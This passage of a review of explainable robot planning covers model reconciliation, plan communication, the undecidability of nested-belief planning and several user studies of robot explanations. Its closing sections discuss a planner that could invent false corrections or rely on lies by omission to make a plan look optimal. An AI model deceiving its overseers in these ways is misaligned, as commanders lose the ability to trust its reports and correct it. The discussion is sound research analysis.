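4. Is the action waiting for some precondition? If so, the robot names it. If not, the robot has never learned the action.

The user can also contradict the answer. If she says the microwave is open, the robot changes its record and offers the action again.

The researchers tested the robot's explanations and its suggested remedies in 40 simulated situations, running each three times. The explanations were always correct when the robot had not located an object, and 79% were correct when a precondition was missing. Of its suggestions for finding a missing object, 78% were correct. The same language model did considerably worse when given a camera image instead of the robot's records. Many of the mistakes about preconditions came from odd names in those records. A kitchen cabinet was listed under its IKEA product name, and the model sometimes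 mistook it for a bag. Adding a glossary of such names raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%.

That improvement was measured in only 11 situations. One of the researchers and the language model that had produced the answers both graded them, and their grades mostly agreed, but no users judged whether the explanations helped. The language model was a small one from 2025, so a current one would probably make fewer mistakes with names. A more lasting limitation is that the system explains why a single action is unavailable but does not show that a whole plan is the best. It also loses the guarantee that what the robot tells the user matches the robot's records, because a misreading can produce a false explanation.

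### Choosing the most informative thing to say

An observer may have no false beliefs about the task but not know what the robot intends to do. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, consider which steps of a plan a robot should mention first in that case. Their robot models the observer's beliefs as a probability for each goal and each uncertain fact, and uses these to work out which plans she considers likely. It then mentions the steps that most increase the probability she gives to its actual plan.

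Suppose the observer considers four plans of the same length equally likely. All four pass through the central corridor, two of them, including the robot's, involve picking up a red circle, and only the robot's ends at the bottom door. If the robot mentions the corridor, the probability the observer gives its plan stays at 25%. Mentioning the circle raises it to 50%, and mentioning the door raises it to 100%. To choose the best N steps to mention, the robot tries every combination, which is 120 for three steps out of ten and 142,506 for five out of thirty.

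Ten people guessed a warehouse robot's goal from three options as it revealed its plan one step at a time. When the robot began with the most informative steps, they were right 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two steps. They needed about half the plan to reach the same accuracy when the robot described it backwards, and nearly all of it when the robot described it in order. The study is small, and the paper cites nothing later than 2021, so the work may be older than the paper's date.

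The method does not ensure that the observer will approve of the plan. She may know exactly where the robot is going and still think it is taking a foolish route. The method also requires the robot's actual plan to be among those she considers possible. A commander who is certain that P2–P3 is on fire gives the robot's route zero probability, and hearing more of its steps will not change that.

### Beliefs about beliefs

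The compiled problem stays small partly because the observer has a definite belief about every fact and the agent ignores what the observer thinks the agent believes. The problem grows much larger if the observer can be unsure. With n fluents there are 2ⁿ states, and the observer may consider any non-empty set of them possible, which gives 2^(2ⁿ) − 1 sets. Three fluents give 255 sets, and ten give more than 10³⁰⁸. The number is still finite, so a planner could in principle examine every case and establish that no plan exists if there is none.

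*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) uses a logic that can express such doubts. It distinguishes what is true from what an agent knows, and allows the either-or beliefs that the compiled problem excludes. The agent may be mistaken, but the user's knowledge is treated as the truth, so the logic only has to represent the agent's knowledge. Under certain conditions, the reasoning reduces to ordinary logic. An explanation is a different sequence of actions, or an extra piece of knowledge, with which the agent would have reached its goal. Belle defines these explanations but leaves the algorithms to other work.

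Relaxing the second restriction has more serious consequences. Suppose the robot reports a blocked path over a radio link that sometimes loses messages. When the commander's reply arrives, the robot knows that she knows. She can't tell whether her reply arrived, so the robot acknowledges it, and then the robot can't tell whether the acknowledgement arrived. Each message that gets through adds another level of "she knows that it knows that she knows", without limit. Even a single fact can therefore lead to infinitely many situations.

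A planner cannot establish that no plan exists by checking situations one by one when there are infinitely many of them. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that planning with unlimited nested beliefs is undecidable when there are several agents, which means that no method can determine in every case whether a plan exists. Their proof uses the structure of the beliefs as a computer's unlimited memory. A method that always determined whether a plan exists could therefore also determine whether any given program will ever stop, which is known to be impossible.

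No algorithm can therefore translate every such problem into a classical one, because classical planning is decidable and the translation would make the original problem decidable too. A fixed limit on depth, like the one Muise and colleagues use, makes the number of situations finite again, so translation becomes possible. The claim that planning for an observer is no harder than classical planning thus depends on restrictions like this one.

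### When the task itself changes continuously

Even an agent that knows M_H exactly can face an undecidable problem if the task involves continuous change. According to the doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, planning for such hybrid systems is undecidable in general, even when the agent only has to find out whether any plan exists. When a planner fails, neither the agent nor the observer can tell whether the task is impossible or the planner has not found the answer.

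Deciding whether a system can reach its goal is easier for some restricted systems. If the only continuous quantities are clocks that all run at the same rate, the problem is PSPACE-complete, as in classical planning. According to the thesis, allowing even one clock to stop and restart makes the problem undecidable.

The thesis's version of model reconciliation deals with an observer who expects a plan where none exists. The agent follows the possible sequences of discrete steps in the observer's model and uses linear programming to check whether the continuous quantities allow each one. If they don't, it looks for a set of conditions that cannot all hold, but where dropping any one would let the rest hold. For example, a robot's battery is at 30%, it loses 2% a minute, the trip takes at least 20 minutes, and the charge can't fall below zero. Removing any one of these four conditions would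 make the trip possible, so together they explain why it is not.

Such an explanation accounts for one sequence of steps at a time. To show that no plan exists, the thesis uses a separate analysis that searches only up to a bound, so it cannot rule out a longer plan.

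## Whether people understand the behaviour that results

A planner treats its plan as understood once the plan is valid, or optimal, in the corrected M_H, but a person who has the same facts may still reach a different conclusion. A few experiments, most of them small, make it possible to compare the planner's result with what people conclude.

### Judging a rescue robot's plans

Chakraborti and colleagues tested balanced plans on people in their 2019 paper. Each of the 27 participants played the external commander in a mock search-and-rescue mission with 12 maps. Each time, the participant saw the robot's route drawn on her own map of the building, which she knew might differ from the robot's map. She had to decide whether the route was optimal or merely workable. If unsure, she could ask for an explanation, given as a set of changes to her map, or skip to the next map.

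Participants gained 50 points for a correct answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for getting an explanation and none for skipping. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible. Each participant received $10 and a bonus that depended on their score.

On six maps, the participant saw the robot's own best plan. On the others she could instead see an explicable plan, which was the best one on her map and came with no explanation, or a balanced plan with a short explanation. The main comparison uses the two maps that had both explicable and balanced plans:

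| Plan | How it looked on the participant's map | Responses | Share that asked for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot's own best | suboptimal | 29 | about 75–80% |
| balanced | suboptimal | 12 | about 75–80% |
| explicable | optimal | 13 | almost a third |

Chakraborti and colleagues had predicted this pattern. A balanced plan looks suboptimal until the robot explains it, so they expected people to ask about it as often as about the robot's own plan, and to ask less often about an explicable plan.

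The samples are very small, though. Almost a third of 13 responses is four, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 9% to 61%. For nine requests out of 12, the interval is 43% to 95%. The study therefore supports the claim that explicable plans raise fewer questions, but it is too small to show that balanced plans and the robot's own plans raise equally many. The paper also reports 382 responses, although 27 people with 12 maps each can give only 324, and it does not explain the difference.

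A request for an explanation shows that someone had doubts beforehand, but not whether the explanation removed them, which is what matters for a balanced plan. The published results don't include how well people judged balanced plans after reading the shorter explanations.

### Why people asked, and why they did not

The scoring probably led to many of the requests for explanations of explicable plans. Suppose a participant's first judgement is right with probability p. Answering at once earns her 50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20 points on average. If an explanation would make her certain of the right answer, asking first earns 50 − 5 = 45. Asking therefore scores better on average unless she is more than about 93% sure. Even a 1% chance that the plan was impossible would lower the value of answering at once by about 4 points, nearly the 5 points deducted for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues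 also attribute these requests to the caution that the game rewarded and to the effort of working out the best route.

The opposite behaviour is harder to interpret. In 20–25% of cases, participants did not ask about a plan that was suboptimal on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues think these participants had probably overlooked the better route. But a participant who saw the better route might have marked the robot's plan as suboptimal without asking, and one who was confused could skip the map without penalty. The request rate does not distinguish between these possibilities.

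In their 2021 article on model reconciliation, Sreedharan and colleagues report that about 40% did not ask. The 27 people they describe appear to be the same ones, so the higher figure may come from including more of the maps.

Chakraborti and colleagues also found that participants differed a great deal and seemed to fall into two groups, one much more inclined to ask than the other. A value of α chosen for the average person might suit neither group, which supports their earlier suggestion of learning α from each person's reactions.

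### Receiving explanations and giving them

In the 2021 article, participants who asked for an explanation of the robot's plan received one of three kinds at random: every difference between the maps, only the differences in the actions the plan used, or the smallest set of differences that made the plan optimal. Most participants judged the plans correctly with each kind.

When an explanation was complete, the correct answer was always "optimal", so participants who simply trusted the robot would also have done well. The explanations limited to the plan's own actions were a better test, because on four or five of the maps (the article gives both numbers) they showed that the plan worked but not that it was the best. Participants mostly noticed this, which suggests that they were using the corrections and not just accepting whatever the robot did. However, the analysis leaves out everyone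 who didn't ask for an explanation, and comparing routes on a map by eye is about the easiest planning problem there is.

In a companion experiment, Sreedharan and colleagues had people provide the explanations. Participants saw both maps and marked changes on a teammate's map to convince the teammate that the plan was correct and optimal. The twelve people who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference, while the ten who had to use as little information as possible mostly produced the smallest complete explanation. The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that the first group marked everything because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

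Most participants agreed that map changes were necessary to explain a plan, but were less sure that the changes were sufficient. Many added their own notes, some comparing the plan's cost with that of a particular alternative. The instructions had steered everyone towards marking the map, so the experiment doesn't show that people would choose this kind of explanation unprompted.

Evidence about explicable plans alone is more limited. For example, Zhang and colleagues' test with the block-stacking robot measured only whether people found its actions sensible, and people can find an action sensible while being wrong about its purpose.

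### Explaining what the designer wanted

*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) reports a larger experiment on a question the earlier studies left out. People often design a robot's surroundings, so a true explanation of why the robot takes a certain route may hide the fact that someone arranged the room to make that route the best one.

Their explanations have two parts. The first is an ordinary model reconciliation explanation of the robot's plan. The second gives the designer's goal and identifies something the designer could have arranged differently that would have made a plan that did not serve that goal optimal. On standard planning problems, searching for both parts took 8 to 76 seconds on average, compared with less than half a second for an ordinary minimal explanation.

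The 120 participants, recruited online, each chose routes for six robots. Their instructions were to get each robot safely to a flag. The designer wanted them to see advertisements, so the robot's recommended route always passed some, and each advertisement delayed the participant by a few seconds. Half of the scenarios also had a third route that looked shorter but that the robot could not use. One group of 40 received no explanation, another received the robot's reasons (for example, that it was too wide for a gap), and the last received both the robot's reasons and the designer's.

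| Result | No explanation | Robot's reasons | Robot's and designer's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the route without advertisements, out of two | in between | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Chose the route without advertisements, out of three | below 35% | 35% | 9.2% |
| Chose the impossible route, out of three | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Average trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Average trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

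People who learned that the designer wanted them to see advertisements trusted the robot and the designer more, and avoided the advertisements much less often, than people who received only the robot's reasons. Their comments suggest they understood the explanation. Several described the designer's aim correctly, while some people in the other group wondered why the robot kept choosing routes with advertisements. Average satisfaction with the explanations was nearly the same in both groups, so a satisfaction questionnaire would not have shown the difference.

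Caglar and colleagues count avoiding the advertisements as success, because participants received a fixed payment and lost time by watching. But nobody had told participants to avoid them. One wrote that following the designer's wish was the right choice because otherwise "you might be failing the brief". This was a reasonable reading of the task, since watching took only a few seconds. The lower success rate is therefore weak evidence that the explanation harmed anyone, and better evidence that accurately understanding someone's intentions can make people more willing to go along with them.

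### Correct facts and limited reasoning

The row about the impossible route matters more for the planners in this field. The robot's reasons were meant to rule that route out, and they roughly halved the rate at which people chose it, but people who received them still chose it in 24.2% of cases. The rate should be zero in the planner's calculation, because an observer with the corrected model would know that the route was impossible. One participant still thought that the robot should have been able to get through.

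This is evidence for a common objection to model reconciliation, which is that people are not optimal planners, so giving them the right facts may not be enough. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in their 2021 article and suggest two ways to relax it. The agent could treat its plan as acceptable if its cost is within some margin δ of the best in the corrected model:

C(π, M_H + E) − C\*(M_H + E) < δ.

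The agent could instead compare its plan with only the few best plans in the person's model, since she is most likely to think of those. Both changes allow for a person who overlooks slightly better plans, but neither helps someone who cannot see that the agent's own plan works.

Explaining the plan in a simplified model that leaves out some fluents may help with that. Sreedharan and colleagues say that such abstractions partly account for how much a person can infer. The user studies above do not test this, because all participants saw the same kind of map at the same level of detail.

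Another approach is to answer the person's own question. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, showed 15 people videos of three plans and collected 168 questions about them. About 90% compared a particular decision with an alternative. Most often, people asked why the plan included a certain action at all (75 questions). In another 35 questions, they asked why it used one action and not another.

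Krarup and colleagues turn each question into a constraint on the planning problem and have an ordinary planner solve it again. If someone asks the robot in the hall why it opens the door, the planner looks for a plan without that action and finds the long way round, at a cost of 5 instead of 3. The user can then compare the two plans and ask about the new one. The method requires no estimate of M_H, and it helps someone who knows all the facts but has not worked out their consequences. It is less useful to someone who has the facts wrong, because she cannot tell from comparing the plans which of her beliefs is false.

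In tests, the planner failed to find an alternative plan in time for 86 of 840 randomly generated questions. For the rest, the median extra planning time was below four seconds on every problem. Some of the alternatives were better than the original plans, because this planner does not guarantee optimal ones, so a user who questions a plan may be right.

Twenty volunteers then used the system to understand a plan for a warehouse. Ten saw the differences between plans highlighted and the costs compared, and they gave the explanations a median rating of 4 out of 5. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without these aids, and their median rating was 3. The ratings measure whether people felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they did. Some participants also wanted to know the reasoning behind individual actions.

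A causal explanation can supply that reasoning. "The Fetch tucks in its arm because moving requires it" gives the purpose of the step, which may be all the person wanted. But Krarup and colleagues point out that the causes of a decision do not show that it was the best one. A full causal history can also be too much to take in, which is one of the philosophical arguments they cite for comparing the plan with a specific alternative.

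### What an explanation costs the listener

Most of the planners measure the effort of an explanation by counting its corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether this is reasonable, because participants lost 5 points for requesting an explanation, however long it was. Their only reason to prefer a short one was that it took less time to read. The people who wrote explanations mostly included everything until the researchers told them not to, which suggests they thought a few extra map changes were harmless.

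The requests about explicable plans also suggest that judging a plan takes effort even when the plan needs no explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues conclude that future planners should account for this effort. They also note that two solutions with equal scores can differ in usefulness to a person.

The planners that treat messages as actions could already include such costs, but designers lack the data to set them. They would need to measure how long people take to absorb different corrections and how many mistakes they make afterwards, and these experiments did not vary the explanations in the ways needed to measure this. Until designers have that data, any claim that one balanced plan is better for the observer than another depends on weights the designer has guessed.

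### Accepting a plan without understanding the task

A minimal explanation corrects only the beliefs that keep a person from accepting the current plan. After the robot on the rescue map has explained its best route with two messages, the commander rightly accepts the route but still wrongly believes that the door at P8 is locked. If she then has to direct a second robot near P8, she may send it on a long detour because of that belief.

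Researchers could test whether people understand more than a single plan by giving them a new task and asking what the robot will do. The studies of corrections described here asked people to judge the plan in front of them, so they tested whether people accept a plan, or at most whether they can use a correction on the map it belongs to. Most participants in the 2021 article strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but that is a good sign only if they also got better at predicting what it will do.

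Acceptance may be enough for a single approval, because a commander does not need to know about a door that nobody will use. It is less likely to be enough for people who work with the robot for months. Even an explanation that still holds after later corrections can leave people with false beliefs. Sreedharan and colleagues concede in their book that minimal explanations could also count as lies by omission, because they may stay short by relying on a person's false beliefs.

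### If the corrections can be false

The rule that every correction must agree with M_R is separate from the requirement that the plan be optimal in the corrected M_H. According to Sreedharan and colleagues, the same search through models still works without that rule, but the agent can then make any change to the observer's model.

Allowing the agent to lie makes the search space much larger. The simplest version of the hall example has three fluents and three actions. Leaving action costs aside, each fluent can appear in the initial state, in the goal, and as a precondition, add effect or delete effect of each action, which makes 33 possible features. If the models differ in two of them, a truthful agent has four corrected models to consider, while one that can lie has 2³³, or about 8.6 billion. According to the book, telling the truth may therefore be computationally easier. That holds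 for searching the whole space, but a lie can be shorter than the truth and so be found sooner. Suppose the robot takes a long road because the bridge is closed and the tunnel is flooded. The true explanation takes two messages, but the robot could rule out both shortcuts with one invented order to inspect the long road.

False corrections can also move the two models further apart, and the commander may later discover something that contradicts the corrections. An agent free to lie can make almost any workable plan look like the best one by inventing obstacles to the alternatives. The observer would count as satisfied under the planner's test in every case.

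In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues discuss lies meant to help the team, such as giving a simple false reason when the true one would take too long to explain. They cite user studies in which lay people seemed open to such lies if they were guaranteed to improve the team's results. An agent can rarely guarantee this, because its sensors may be faulty or it may have overlooked something. They warn that people could judge a robot much more harshly for a lie that goes wrong than for an honest mistake.
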